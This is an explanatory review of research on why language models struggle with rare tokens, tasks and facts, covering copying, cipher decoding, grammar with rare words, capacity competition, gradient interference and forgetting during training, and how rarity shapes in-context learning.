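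The gap between common and rare tokens was widest when copying first appeared. After 512 of Pythia's 143,000 training steps, the largest model copied almost nothing, and its few successes were on tokens near the top of the list. By step 1,000 it could copy, and the correlation between copying and list position had a magnitude of about 0.95. This fell to about 0.7 by step 20,000 and stayed there. Since the gap was also similar across model sizes, Niu and colleagues conclude that neither more training nor larger models would close it.

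*Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, by a team that again included Niu and two of the same colleagues, weakens that conclusion. This time the researchers used actual word counts from Pythia's training text, kept only lowercase words that are single tokens, and matched word lengths across four frequency bands of 703 words each. The most common words in the top band occur about 150 times as often as the rarest words in the bottom one. Models with 160 million to 1.4 billion parameters copied at least 92.9 percent of sequences correctly in every band. Frequency had a statistically significant effect only in the 70-million-parameter model, whose accuracy rose from 30 percent in the bottom band to 67 percent in the top one.

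The second study suggests that rarity by itself does little harm to copying, at least over the range of frequencies compared. Much of the gap in the first study may come from what rare tokens usually are, such as word fragments, foreign scripts and odd strings of symbols. But the two studies aren't perfectly comparable. The 160-million-parameter model scored only about half as well on common words in the first study as in the second, so the setups must differ in other ways that matter. The researchers also left a band of still rarer words out of the main comparison, because only 97 words in it passed their filters.

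Changing the rule slightly can reduce accuracy far more. In another of Niu and colleagues' tests, each demonstration listed four random tokens and then repeated one of them, always from the same position. The 12-billion-parameter Pythia model was right 90 percent of the time when the rule was to repeat the last token and 78 percent for the first, but only 22 percent for the second and 30 percent for the third. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters showed the same pattern, with 99 percent for the last token and 40 percent for the second. A program that could copy the token at any given position would do equally well on all four. These models seem to have learned only a few particular kinds of copying, although nobody has counted how often each kind occurs in ordinary text.

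### Whether rare words use a different mechanism

A network might copy common and rare words equally accurately but use a different mechanism for each. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* looked for such a difference by comparing circuits. A circuit is a small set of connections between a network's components that is enough to do a task. To find one, the researchers ran the network on a prompt and on a corrupted version in which random tokens replaced the repeated ones. They then fed each connection the signal from the corrupted run and discarded the connection if the output barely changed. They did this three times for each of the four frequency bands and three times for a mixture of all four, in each of five models, which gave 75 circuits.

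Differences between the circuits for different bands are weak evidence of specialization, because repeating the search on a single band also gave quite different circuits. In the largest model, two circuits from the same band shared only 39 percent of the connections found in either. In the 410-million-parameter model, the circuits for the rarest band kept 4.9 percent of the connections on average, compared with 4.1 percent for the most common band. Two circuits from the same band also had slightly more in common than two from different bands.

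The researchers therefore tested what the differences do by adding the connections that appeared in the circuits for only one band to those that appeared for every condition. In the 410-million-parameter model, this raised accuracy on that band by 45 percentage points and on the others by 43, so connections that had seemed specific to rare words were almost as useful for common ones. In another test, the researchers copied the hidden state at the last token from one prompt to another. Models with at least 160 million parameters then gave the first prompt's answer at least 94 percent of the time, and whether the two prompts came from the same band made almost no difference.

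This negative result is convincing only if the method can find real differences, so the researchers tested it on small networks trained to follow two rules that used different components. The method told the two apart. They also found no separate mechanisms for rare words in a smaller study of subject–verb agreement. For copying, however, circuits from the two rarer bands in the largest model scored 92 percent on common words, while circuits from the two more common bands scored 72 percent on rare ones. Rare words may need a few more of the same connections, since the rare-word circuits for copying were larger and the asymmetry mostly disappeared or reversed for agreement.

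### Ciphers with common and uncommon shifts

In a cipher test, researchers can vary the task by changing how many places each letter is shifted, and vary the answer by changing the message. GPT-4's accuracy in 2023 depended on both. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) reports that it decoded 51 percent of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sentence and 13 percent when it was an unlikely series of words. GPT-4 counted letters correctly 97 percent of the time when the answer was 30 and 17 percent when it was 29, a number that people write less often.

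McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-4 to decode a sentence written in the rare 2-place shift cipher. The correct answer was *Well, if they don't come, so be it*, and GPT-4 answered *Well, if there isn't cake, to be it*. It got several words right and filled in the rest with other English words. This single example looks more like GPT-4 did the right task imprecisely and used its prior over answers to fill the gaps. If it had replaced the rare task with the familiar rot-13, as the mixed view suggests it might, its answer would have begun with *Ltaa*.

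Models do much better on rare shifts when they write out the steps. *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024) tested GPT-4 on all 25 shifts. GPT-4 scored zero on most of them when it had to answer directly. When the prompt showed it how to shift each letter in turn, its average accuracy rose to 32 percent. So GPT-4 could carry out some of the rare shifts that it failed when answering directly.

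*STRATEGY-INDUCT* (Chen, Huang and Chen, 2026) repeated the test on a wider range of models, with 25 common seven-letter strings for each shift. It compared a short request for step-by-step reasoning with a method in which a model first writes its own instructions. The model sees three coded words without their answers, writes a strategy for decoding each, and turns the strategies into a general instruction for the task.

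| Model | Step-by-step request | Self-written instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 44% | 61% |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro (experimental) | 55% | 71% |
| GPT-4o mini | 77% | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 80% | 85% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 98% | 98% |

In the largest models, the instruction helped most on uncommon shifts. Chen and colleagues suggest that it prompts the model to continue from the other end of the alphabet when it reaches one end. However, GPT-4o mini performed worse with the instruction.

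OpenAI's o3-mini, a small reasoning model released in early 2025, made only 10 errors in 625 attempts with either prompt. Even if all ten were on the same shift, it decoded every word in the other 24. So the rarity of the shift no longer matters much for a model that reasons at length. A third prompt reduced o3-mini's score to 25 percent, but Chen and colleagues attribute this to answers in the wrong format rather than a failure to decode.

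All these words were probable, so the test can't show whether improbable answers are still harder. McCoy and colleagues found in 2024 that they still were for o1. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (Musawi and Lu, 2025) tested models on both English texts and random nonsense words, and asked them to encode as well as decode. The table shows the share of the 25 texts of each kind that GPT-4o got completely right.

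| Task | Text | Shift of 3 | Shift of 6 | Shift of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding | English | 100% | 80% | 68% |
| Decoding | Nonsense | 28% | 40% | 32% |
| Encoding | English | 64% | 0% | 0% |
| Encoding | Nonsense | 4% | 0% | 4% |

When decoding, GPT-4o wrote out how each letter changes without being asked to. When encoding, it gave the answer directly, and it failed completely on English texts with the two rarer shifts. Nonsense words lowered accuracy even for the familiar 3-place shift. Musawi and Lu suggest that the model had memorized what some English words look like in that cipher. Tokenizers also tend to split nonsense words into unusual tokens, which could make their letters harder to follow, so the text's low probability may not be the only cause.

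Another prompt asked for a complete table of letter substitutions, then the encoded or decoded text. GPT-4o produced a valid table 99 percent of the time, and every valid table was correct. But it got only 10 percent of the English texts right with a shift of 6 and 2 percent with a shift of 9, averaged over encoding and decoding. Demonstrations that made the task clearer wouldn't fix these errors, because the model could already state the rule for these rare shifts but failed to apply it.

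### Grammar with rare words

Grammar can be tested without relying on reasoning in words. Researchers give a model two sentences that differ in one respect, only one of which is correct, and check which one the model assigns the higher probability. Random guessing would be right half the time.

In *LongTail-Swap*, Algayres, Saint-James and colleagues (2025) used this method on 16 small models trained on either 10 million or 100 million words, so they could count exactly how often each word appeared in a model's training data. They made incorrect sentences by swapping words between correct ones. Swapping *cat* and *boat* gives *The boat is sleeping on the mat*, which tests word meaning. Swapping *sleep* and *sleeping* gives *He couldn't sleeping last night*, which tests inflection. A third test covered agreement, with errors such as *the strategists analyzes*.

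In the models trained on 10 million words, accuracy on meaning was 32 percentage points lower for the rarest words than for the most common ones. Accuracy fell by 20 points on inflection and 13 on agreement. With 100 million words of training, the drops were 29, 18 and 8 points, and accuracy on agreement no longer had a statistically reliable relationship with word frequency. Algayres and colleagues suggest that tokenization could explain why inflection and agreement suffer less. If the tokenizer splits a rare word like *strategists* into a stem and a separate *s*, the model can apply the rule to the *s*, which is very common, even if it hasn't learned the stem.

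The meaning of a rare word has no such common part to stand in for it, but the models still did better than chance on words they had seen only once. When the researchers put a training sentence containing the rare word before the test sentence, accuracy on meaning rose by about 5 points for words seen fewer than eight times. A prompt can therefore supply some of the information the models didn't learn in training. Adding the sentence usually lowered accuracy on more common words and on the other two tests.

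Larger models show a similar division. *FreqBLiMP* (White and Arase, 2026) rebuilt a standard set of 67 grammar tests with words of controlled frequency. One pair contrasts *This taxonomy alters these dealerships* with the incorrect *This taxonomy alters this dealerships*. The rarest nouns, verbs and adjectives in the tests occur once every 6 million to 60 million words. The seven base models tested, with about 4 to 72 billion parameters, assigned much lower probabilities to sentences with these words than to sentences with common words, but their accuracy at picking the correct sentence was only 0.6 to 2.6 points lower.

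That average hides large differences between tests. White and Arase asked six of the models directly whether each sentence was acceptable. For these models, accuracy fell by 15 points on one test of the passive, which requires knowing whether a verb can take an object. For example, we can say *splicers weren't readjusted* but not *splicers weren't flounced*. Accuracy fell by 18 points on a test with *himself* and *herself*, where the model has to know that a *bhikkhuni*, a Buddhist nun, is female. Accuracy on agreement held up, and it rose by 5 points on one test where another noun came between the subject and its verb. Common words can mislead a model here. *The man bags* is correct if *bags* is a verb, but *man bags* is also a familiar phrase.

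So the models keep the rule but lack particular facts about the words. With rare verbs, a test of the passive becomes a test of vocabulary, for people as well as models. Three native speakers judged 720 of the pairs. On tests where the models had declined, the speakers couldn't decide on 16 percent of the pairs with common words and 33 percent of those with the rarest, often because they didn't know a word. When White and Arase kept only pairs on which at least two speakers chose the intended sentence, the models' decline on these tests shrank from 6.7 points to 4.2, so some of the original decline came from unclear test sentences.

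These results are hard to reconcile with a simple form of the co-occurrence view. White and Arase looked up pairs of grammatically linked words, such as a verb and its object, in a large corpus of American English. The share of pairs that never occurred in the corpus rose from 18 percent in sentences built from common words to 86 percent in sentences built from the rarest words, but the models' average accuracy fell by only 1.5 points. The word frequencies come from general word lists rather than the models' training text, but a difference this large is unlikely to depend on the choice of corpus. Models evidently don't need to have seen two words together to combine them grammatically.

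### Learning a rare construction from common ones

A grammatical rule can be rare too. English speakers normally say *five beautiful days*, but they also accept *a beautiful five days*, where the singular *a* comes before a plural noun. In *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, Misra and Mahowald (2024) found this construction 2,448 times in a corpus of 100 million words, about 0.02 percent of its sentences and utterances. They trained small transformers on the corpus and tested them on new examples. A model had to score the correct phrase higher than all four faulty versions, such as *a five beautiful days* and *beautiful five days*, so guessing would succeed about 6 percent of the time.

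The models scored about 70 percent. Models that predict each word only from the one or three words before it scored zero. Misra and Mahowald then removed every example of the construction they could find and trained new models from scratch. These still scored 47 percent, although their training data contained few or no examples of the construction.

To test whether the models had a general preference for some word orders, Misra and Mahowald replaced the construction throughout the corpus with an impossible version, such as *five beautiful a days*. Models trained on this text scored only 37 percent on the impossible version, which they had seen many times, and about 43 percent on the correct one, which they had not. To test whether examples missed by the search could explain the results, they kept 300 faulty versions in the text to imitate such examples, and their conclusions didn't change.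 The models must have learned the correct construction from something in the rest of the corpus.

One source was phrases like *a few days is all we need*, which also treat a plural amount as a single thing. When the researchers removed these related phrases as well, the models assigned new examples of the construction 36.5 percent lower probability on average. Removing the same amount of other text had much less effect. The related phrases mattered mainly for models trained without the construction itself. Models trained on examples with many different adjectives, numbers and nouns generalized better than models trained on a few examples repeated many times.

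Counting how often a task appears can therefore underestimate how much a model could have learned about it. But learning transfers to a rare pattern only if more frequent patterns share parts with it. For example, *a few days is* and *a beautiful five days* share a way of treating amounts. Rot-13 and the 2-place shift also look closely related, because one general procedure covers both. But a network could learn rot-13 as a table of 26 letter pairs, none of which is correct for the 2-place shift. This may be why extensive practice with rot-13 did little to improve GPT-4's direct answers on other shifts.

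### When a familiar task takes over

*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) reports that many models recommend walking when asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. That would be good advice for nearly any other errand at that distance, but the car has to be there to be washed. Unlike GPT-4's answer about cake, this answer would be correct for a more familiar question. The mistake resembles the one in the Bluesmobile example, where task representations competed and a model named a country instead of a manufacturer.

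Hu and colleagues wrote 500 everyday questions of this kind, each with two options. In one, a mechanic at a ramp needs to watch a tractor's drive belt under load, and the user asks whether to bring the tractor or walk over without it. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose wrongly on 3.6 percent of the questions, GPT-5.2 on 8.8 percent, Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 16.2 percent and DeepSeek V3.2 on 36.4 percent. Stronger models have come out since. The error rates also don't measure how often such mistakes happen in ordinary use, because the questions deliberately include a tempting association that favors the wrong answer.

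The prompts contained the information needed for the right answer, so ignorance is an unlikely explanation. To test more carefully whether models lack knowledge or misuse it, Hu and colleagues wrote 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each question gives a description that fits both scientists, adds one fact that rules out one of them, and asks who is being described. The researchers also asked about that fact separately for each scientist.

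With little reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the wrong scientist 24 percent of the time. In 61 percent of those errors, it had answered both separate questions correctly. More reasoning reduced its error rate to 6 percent and DeepSeek's from 37 to 11 percent, but GPT-5.2 improved only slightly and Gemini did not improve. Putting both scientists' profiles in the prompt removed nearly all the errors, and six of the eight combinations of model and reasoning setting made none. Gemini helped write these questions, so its scores are hard to compare with the others'.

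Hu and colleagues explain these errors with a version of the hidden-task view. A prompt contains several cues, such as *50 metres* and *car wash*, and each cue suggests a task. They prove that the model gives the wrong answer if the cue and task behind it are much more common in training than the right ones. But the result depends heavily on an assumption that the rest of the prompt doesn't change the relative odds of the two cues. Xie and colleagues' ideal reasoner would use the whole prompt, so a single fact could rule out one scientist and settle the answer. Hu and colleagues expect their assumption to hold when two cues seldom appear together in training, because the model has then had little chance to learn which one should decide the answer. If they are right, the errors occur because the combination of cues is rare, even though each cue is common.

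Hu and colleagues couldn't test this directly because they couldn't count the cues without access to the models' training text. They did check whether models tended to choose the more famous scientist, measuring fame by the length, page views and links of each scientist's Wikipedia article. Models instead erred less often when the wrong scientist was the more famous of the two. GPT-5.2 with more reasoning erred on 8 percent of these questions and 14 percent of the others, and every other model setting showed the same tendency. Hu and colleagues suggest that the errors come from narrower associations between a scientist and a particular prize, employer or field.

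## Why rare tasks are lost during training, and what model size and data change

A model may fail at a rare task because it has seen too few examples, or because it learns a little from each example and then loses it while training on other text. In the first case, longer training on the same mixture should eventually solve the problem, because the model will keep seeing examples of the task. In the second case, longer training may not help, but a larger model or a different arrangement of the same examples might.

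Huang and colleagues argue that overwriting is a large part of the problem. They start from a standard formula for how a model's loss falls with its number of parameters $N$ and its number of training tokens $D$:

$$L = L_0 + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here $L_0$ is the loss that no model can avoid. Unlimited data removes the last term but leaves the middle one. If $\alpha$ is 0.46, a published estimate, multiplying the number of parameters by ten shrinks the middle term to about a third of its size. Suppose the middle term is 0.30 for a small model and 0.10 for a large one, and the large model has trained long enough to bring its last term down to 0.10. The large model is then 0.20 above the minimum, while the small one can never get closer than 0.30. The small model must therefore be unable to learn some part of the data, however long it trains. The formula doesn't show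 which part, and it may not hold for unlimited data.

### Which features a small network keeps

To find out what small models miss, Huang and colleagues trained simple networks on a mixture of 32 regression tasks. Each task has its own features, which are directions in the input that affect its outputs, and some features are stronger than others. The network first compresses the input into $N$ numbers that all the tasks share. A separate output layer for each task then computes the answer from them. A network of width $N$ therefore has room for $N$ features. The lowest average loss comes from keeping those with the highest utility:

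$$u_{k,j} = \pi_k\, \lambda_{k,j}$$

where $\pi_k$ is the share of training examples that come from task $k$, and $\lambda_{k,j}$ is the strength of that task's $j$-th feature.

For example, suppose that 95 percent of the examples come from a common task and 5 percent from a rare one, and that each task's features have strengths of 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on.

| Rank | Feature | Utility |
|---|---|---|
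| 1 | Common task, first | 0.95 × 1 = 0.950 |
| 2 | Common task, second | 0.95 × 1/4 = 0.238 |
| 3 | Common task, third | 0.95 × 1/9 = 0.106 |
| 4 | Common task, fourth | 0.95 × 1/16 = 0.059 |
| 5 | Rare task, first | 0.05 × 1 = 0.050 |
| 6 | Common task, fifth | 0.95 × 1/25 = 0.038 |

A network with room for four features keeps none from the rare task. Replacing the common task's fourth feature with the rare task's strongest would raise the average loss by 0.009. A network with room for five would keep the rare task's strongest feature, but not its second, which ranks tenth. Changing the data can have the same effect as adding width. If the rare task's share rose from 5 to 6 percent, its strongest feature would rank fourth, with a utility of 0.060 against 0.059 for the common task's fourth feature.

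A task's complexity matters as well as its frequency. In this setting, a complex task is one whose feature strengths fall slowly, so a network needs many features to do it well. When Huang and colleagues gave the tasks different complexities, frequency alone no longer predicted the order in which wider networks learned features, but utility still did.

The trained networks' losses closely matched these predictions. The tasks that had not fitted into a network stayed unlearned even after a million training steps instead of 100,000, so a lack of training doesn't explain the small networks' limits in this setting. Dalla Riva had shown that a network under pressure to stay simple first loses the distinctions with the smallest gain, and utility measures that gain for each feature.

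### How common tasks undo rare ones

Utility predicts what a network has learned by the end of training, but it doesn't explain how the network loses a task it has begun to learn. Each training step moves the weights down the gradient, the direction that most quickly reduces the loss on the current batch of examples. Updates for common tasks can undo earlier updates for a rare task, an effect called gradient interference.

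Huang and colleagues illustrate this with a single neuron and two tasks. The neuron's weights point in some direction, at an angle $\theta$ that is zero when the neuron serves only the common task and 90 degrees when it serves only the rare one. An example of the rare task turns the neuron towards the rare task by $\eta \sin 2\theta$, where $\eta$ depends on the learning rate, and an example of the common task turns it back by the same amount. When the angle is small, each common example multiplies it by about $1 - 2\eta$. After $G$ common examples in a row,

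$$\theta_G \approx (1 - 2\eta)^G\, \theta_0$$

If $\eta$ is 0.01, 82 percent of the angle is left after 10 common examples, 13 percent after 100, and 0.004 percent after 500. If the next rare example comes only after those 500, the neuron has to learn the rare task almost from scratch. With two neurons, each task can have its own neuron.

For larger networks, they prove that the pull of the common tasks depends on how much of those tasks the network still has to learn:

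$$\lVert G_F \rVert \le 2\sqrt{\lambda_1\, \delta_F}$$

The left side is the size of the common tasks' combined gradient, $\lambda_1$ is the highest utility among their features, and $\delta_F$ is the part of the common tasks that the network doesn't yet capture. If $\delta_F$ falls to a hundredth of its value, the upper limit on the gradient's size falls to a tenth. A wide network can learn the common tasks almost completely, and their gradients then become too weak to erase much of what it has learned about rare tasks. A narrow network can always improve further on the common tasks, so their gradients keep changing its weights.

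To separate forgetting from rarity, the researchers varied the gap between exposures to a rare task while holding its overall frequency constant. They withheld the task for a fixed number of steps and then put a group of its examples into one batch. With batches of 512 examples and a frequency of about 6 in 10,000, each group has about 20 rare examples when the gap is 64 steps and about 390 when it is 1,280. Networks of every width retained less of the rare task when the gaps were longer, but the narrow ones lost far more. Narrow networks learned some of the task at each exposure and lost nearly all of it before the next, while wide networks retained enough for later exposures to add to it. The gap had little effect on the common tasks.

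This is good evidence that timing matters, but longer gaps also meant fewer updates that included the rare task. A network probably learns less from one update on 390 examples than from twenty updates on about 20 examples each, particularly because training capped the size of each gradient. Part of the disadvantage of long gaps could come from learning less from each example, rather than from forgetting more between exposures. However, measurements taken during training show the forgetting directly.

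### Invented tasks in ordinary training text

Huang and colleagues then looked for the same effects in language models. They trained OLMo models with 4 million, 20 million, 300 million, 1 billion and 4 billion parameters on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text, with two invented tasks inserted into it. They chose 100 tokens at random and assigned each a value from 0 to 99. The text never states these values. Every instance of a task is three tokens long.

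In the comparison task, the third token indicates whether the first has a lower value than the second. For instance, the label *pony* in *address analyze pony* means that it does, and the label *provisional* in *cavities misconduct provisional* means that it doesn't. In the modular addition task, the third token is the one whose value equals the sum of the first two tokens' values, minus 100 if the sum is 100 or more. If the first two tokens have values of 70 and 45, the third is the token with a value of 15.

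Each task has 10,000 possible pairs. The researchers used half for training and half for testing, so a model could do well on the test only if it had learned something about how the tokens' values are related. The tasks' frequencies ranged from 7.8 × 10⁻³ to 2.4 × 10⁻⁸, which they describe as roughly 1,000 instances per batch down to one every ten batches. At the lowest rate, a run of 50,000 batches contains about 5,000 instances, or about one per training pair. They also estimated how often predicting ordinary text requires similar skills, such as completing *it has increased from 20 to* with a larger number, to check that the inserted tasks were realistically rare.

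The larger models learned the tasks at lower frequencies than the smaller ones could, and their accuracy on the unseen pairs also rose. On modular addition, only the larger models trained at higher frequencies showed grokking, in which a model first memorises its training examples and much later learns to solve new ones.

The experiment compared models of different sizes at points where they predicted ordinary text equally well, because small models might simply learn everything more slowly. When the comparison task appeared about 10 to 100 times per batch, models of all sizes had roughly the same loss on it at these points. When it appeared once per batch, the smaller models' losses levelled off one after another, while the larger models kept improving. Larger models also reached a lower loss on this rare version of the task with the same amount of computation.

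In the gap experiment, the task appeared once in every batch, 10 times every 10 batches, and so on up to 100 times every 100 batches. Wide gaps raised the loss on the task, but shorter gaps made almost no difference. As in the regression experiment, wider gaps also meant that fewer updates included the task.

### Features and gradients inside the models

To compare new pairs, a model needs some record of the tokens' order. Huang and colleagues found one in a model that had learned the comparison task, as a single direction in the first layer's hidden states. When they replaced a token's position along this direction with another token's, the model's answer changed as expected 96 percent of the time. Models that had learned modular addition represented the numbers with waves of different frequencies, which suit addition that wraps around after 99.

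These features appeared sooner in larger models and at higher task frequencies, and models that had them were more accurate on the unseen pairs. For the comparison task, the researchers used a linear probe to measure the feature across models. The intervention shows that a model uses the feature once it has learned the task, but it doesn't show that partly trained models use whatever the probe finds in them.

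They also examined gradients during comparison runs with 100 instances every 100 batches. They calculated which direction in the weights would best reduce the loss over all 10,000 pairs, using only the first-layer neurons that mattered most for the task. Then they measured the cosine similarity between that direction and each batch's gradient. A similarity of 1 means the two directions are the same, and 0 means they are perpendicular, so moving along one has no first-order effect on the other.

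| Model | Similarity to the task direction |
|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters, whole batch with the task | 0.08 ± 0.02 |
| 300 million parameters, whole batch with the task | 0.04 ± 0.04 |
| 1 billion parameters, ordinary text only | 0.00008 ± 0.02 |
| 20 million parameters, ordinary text only | 0.10 ± 0.09 |

In the 1-billion-parameter model, ordinary text hardly affected the task direction, so the signal from the inserted examples stood out. In the 20-million-parameter model, ordinary text pushed the same neurons strongly and erratically. Its average similarity was positive, however, which taken literally means that ordinary text slightly helped the task on average. This measurement is therefore better evidence of noise than of ordinary text steadily undoing what the model had learned. Larger models kept more of their improvement on the task after each group of inserted examples, which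 is stronger evidence for forgetting.

The researchers present their account as part of the explanation, alongside differences in what models can represent and in how efficiently they use data. They did not test larger language models, models trained for unusually long, or tasks with extreme frequencies. They varied task complexity only in the regression networks, because complexity is hard to define for natural tasks. Their models differed mainly in width, so the results provide little evidence about the effect of depth.

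### When thousands of exposures aren't enough

*Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (Gu, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence about the effect of longer training on ordinary text. The study mixed invented biographies with web text. In one experiment, a 70-million-parameter model trained on 320,000 biographies. When these made up 10 to 25 percent of the training data, the model remembered almost none of the facts in them, and it began to improve steadily only above 30 percent. At 20 percent, accuracy was still near zero even when training continued until the model had seen each biography about 3,000 times.

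The number of exposures therefore can't be the whole explanation. Models with 360 million parameters learned other invented facts after a few hundred exposures, so a count that is enough in one data mixture may be far too low in another.

Gu and colleagues compare a model with limited capacity to someone packing a knapsack. To get the lowest loss, the model should use its capacity wherever each unit reduces the loss most. If web text offers more than the biographies do, a model can leave out nearly all the biographies even though it has enough capacity to store them. A larger model gains less from each extra unit spent on web text, so the biographies eventually become worth storing. The theory predicts that the lowest frequency at which a model learns a fact falls with its capacity $M$ as

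$$f_{\text{min}} \propto \frac{1}{M^{\alpha + 1}}$$

where $\alpha$ describes how quickly the loss on web text falls with capacity. In their experiment, the fitted exponent was 1.15, against a prediction of 1.28. At 1.15, a model with ten times the capacity can learn facts that are about 14 times as rare.

The same sudden jump appeared in experiments that mixed in problems about calculating the slope between two points, so it isn't limited to isolated facts. But the theory assumes the model has already found the best solution for its size. It supports the idea that tasks compete for capacity, but doesn't show that any task was learned and then overwritten.

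### Watching a fact fade

To find evidence of overwriting, researchers have to track what a model has learned over time. In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) inserted passages about fictional things, such as the Zorgon-Calidus government of Mars, into the training of OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters. In most runs, they showed the model each passage ten times, 100 training steps apart, either word for word or in paraphrase.

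After each exposure to a fact, the correct completions became more probable, but this gain shrank as training continued on other text. Each doubling of the time since the last exposure removed a roughly constant share of the gain. Chang and colleagues infer that there is a longest interval between exposures at which a model can still learn a fact. Gains add up only if the fact returns before the previous gain has disappeared, so longer training won't help with facts that return later than that. Chang and colleagues estimated this limit by extrapolating the trend beyond their measurements, so its exact length is uncertain.

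The 7-billion-parameter model gained more from each exposure than the smaller one, but models that had already trained on more text gained no more than earlier versions. Repeating a passage word for word produced larger gains than paraphrasing it, but those gains generally faded faster. With batches one-sixteenth the usual size, each exposure had a larger immediate effect, but the estimated limit, measured in tokens, became dozens of times shorter.

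Whether a model retains a fact can depend more on how later facts are taught than on how that fact was taught. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) taught a model one fact and then ten others, using either repeated statements or varied examples. The model retained the first fact 37.6 percentage points more often when the later facts came as varied examples than when they came as repeated statements. Changing how the first fact was taught made no clear difference. Sometimes the model could no longer answer questions about the first fact but still gave its statement a higher probability than before training, so a wrong answer doesn't mean the model has completely lost the fact.

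Marek, Cho and Qiu (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, link forgetting to a lack of spare capacity. They continued training models on new material and found that mixing in text generated by the model itself almost eliminated forgetting if the model had spare capacity. A model already close to its capacity could learn new information only by losing some of the old. Lower learning rates also reduced forgetting when capacity wasn't the limit, but the models needed many more steps to learn the new material.

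These studies mostly concern facts, and two of them examine later training instead of the original run. Still, together with the regression experiments, they make it unlikely that rare tasks fail only because a model hasn't seen enough examples. Frequency still matters, because a rare task competes weakly for a model's capacity and the long intervals between its examples give other updates more time to overwrite it.

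### How rarity can encourage learning from the prompt

Rarity has a different effect on a model's ability to learn from its prompt. *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Chan, Santoro and colleagues, 2022) showed a transformer eight pictures of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and had it label a ninth. Every character kept the same label throughout training, so the transformer could either remember the label or, if the character appeared among the first eight pictures, copy it from there.

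To test memory, the researchers asked about characters absent from the context. To test in-context learning, they used two characters the network had never seen and gave them arbitrary labels. As they increased the number of characters in training from 100 to 1,600 and then 12,800, each character became rarer, memory got worse, and in-context learning improved. In-context learning also required characters to appear in bursts, with several copies in the same sequence, because otherwise the network had little to gain from looking back.

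At first, networks were good at one kind of learning or the other. Chan and colleagues obtained both by making some characters much more common than others. They made the probability of each character depend on its rank $x$:

$$p(x) \propto \frac{1}{x^{a}}$$

When $a$ was zero, all characters were equally common, and the network learned from context but remembered almost nothing. When $a$ was 1, close to the value for words in natural languages, the ten most common of the 12,800 characters supplied 29 percent of the examples, and the rarest supplied about 1 in 128,000. The network then remembered the common characters and could still learn new ones from context. Higher values weakened in-context learning.

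The network never memorised the rare characters, whatever the value of $a$. They apparently helped by pushing it to read labels from the context. This agrees with what Yan and colleagues found for minor tasks, and with evidence that training on many different tasks favours general methods. The experiment used pictures, though, and the largest set included rotated and mirrored characters. Some symmetrical characters therefore had more than one label, which also encourages in-context learning. Older recurrent networks, including LSTMs, never rose above chance here, although an LSTM had done best on Xie and colleagues' prompts.

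### Why a wider range of tasks needs more data

Azizian and Hasan (2026), in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, study a related question: how often should training include tasks that are far from typical? A distribution with a heavy tail produces extreme tasks more often than a normal distribution does. For an ideal Bayesian predictor that has seen $T$ examples in its prompt, they prove that the error in identifying the task $\theta^*$ has an upper limit whose main part is proportional to

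$$\frac{1}{T} \ln \frac{1}{\pi(\theta^*)}$$

where $\pi(\theta^*)$ is the prior density of that task. This is the same logarithm that governed how many demonstrations an ideal reasoner needs for a rare task. The table shows it for tasks described by one number, under a normal distribution and a heavy-tailed one with the same variance (a Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom).

| Distance from the typical task, in standard deviations | Normal | Heavy-tailed |
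|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 2.9 | 3.7 |
| 4 | 8.9 | 6.1 |
| 6 | 18.9 | 7.7 |

The heavy tail makes moderately typical tasks slightly harder to identify and very unusual ones much easier. At six standard deviations, the main part of the limit falls to a given level with about 40 percent as many examples.

This calculation assumes the model has learned the whole distribution, but a real model trains on a limited number of tasks. A sample from a heavy-tailed distribution may contain a few extreme tasks with wide gaps between them. A second theorem bounds how much worse a model does on new tasks than on its training tasks. The bound shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of training tasks, but heavy tails and strong dependence between successive items in a sequence make it larger.

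Azizian and Hasan tested these predictions on small transformers. In linear regression with an unlimited supply of training tasks, training on normally distributed tasks worked best for typical test tasks, and training on heavy-tailed ones worked best for test tasks far from typical. The advantage of heavy tails disappeared when there were few training tasks. In an experiment on noisy processes that drift back towards an average, heavy tails hurt performance on typical tasks much less than in linear regression, so the trade-off depends on the problem.

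All their tasks were numerical, and they measured prediction errors instead of the model's beliefs about the task. Their first theorem also doesn't account for the loss of rare tasks through limited capacity or interference. A small network may retain no trace of an unusual task that appeared once in training, even though an ideal reasoner can make good use of it.

### Bigger models, more examples or closer spacing

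The evidence supports three ways to help a model learn a particular rare task. One is to use a larger model, which has more capacity left after learning the common tasks and loses less of the rare task between exposures. A larger model can also help with many rare tasks at once, including ones nobody has identified. But a model ten times as large needs about ten times as much computation per training token.

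If developers know which task they want, it may be cheaper to add examples of it than to train a larger model, as Huang and colleagues suggest. In the biography experiment, making a fact 14 times as frequent would have helped about as much as making the model ten times larger. A task that makes up one millionth of the training data would still be a tiny share of it after a 14-fold increase. The exact ratio is unlikely to hold for other tasks.

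Showing examples of a rare task more often displaces other training data, however, so nobody can do this for every rare task at once. Gu and colleagues found that a 410-million-parameter model learned almost nothing from 1.28 million biographies. When they kept only a quarter of the biographies and showed those more often, accuracy over the full set rose to 24 percent, so the model must have learned nearly all of the ones they kept. Accuracy was 40 percent when they kept 56 percent of the biographies, but near zero when they kept 62.5 percent. Shorter versions of the facts can reduce how much other data is displaced. In an experiment on real Wikipedia biographies, adding brief summaries equal to 30 percent of the original text multiplied the number of facts learned by 20.

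Closer spacing keeps the number of examples the same but shortens the longest gaps between them. The gap experiments suggest that this helps most in small models and helps little when the gaps are already short. It would not help with a feature that ranks too low for the model to keep.

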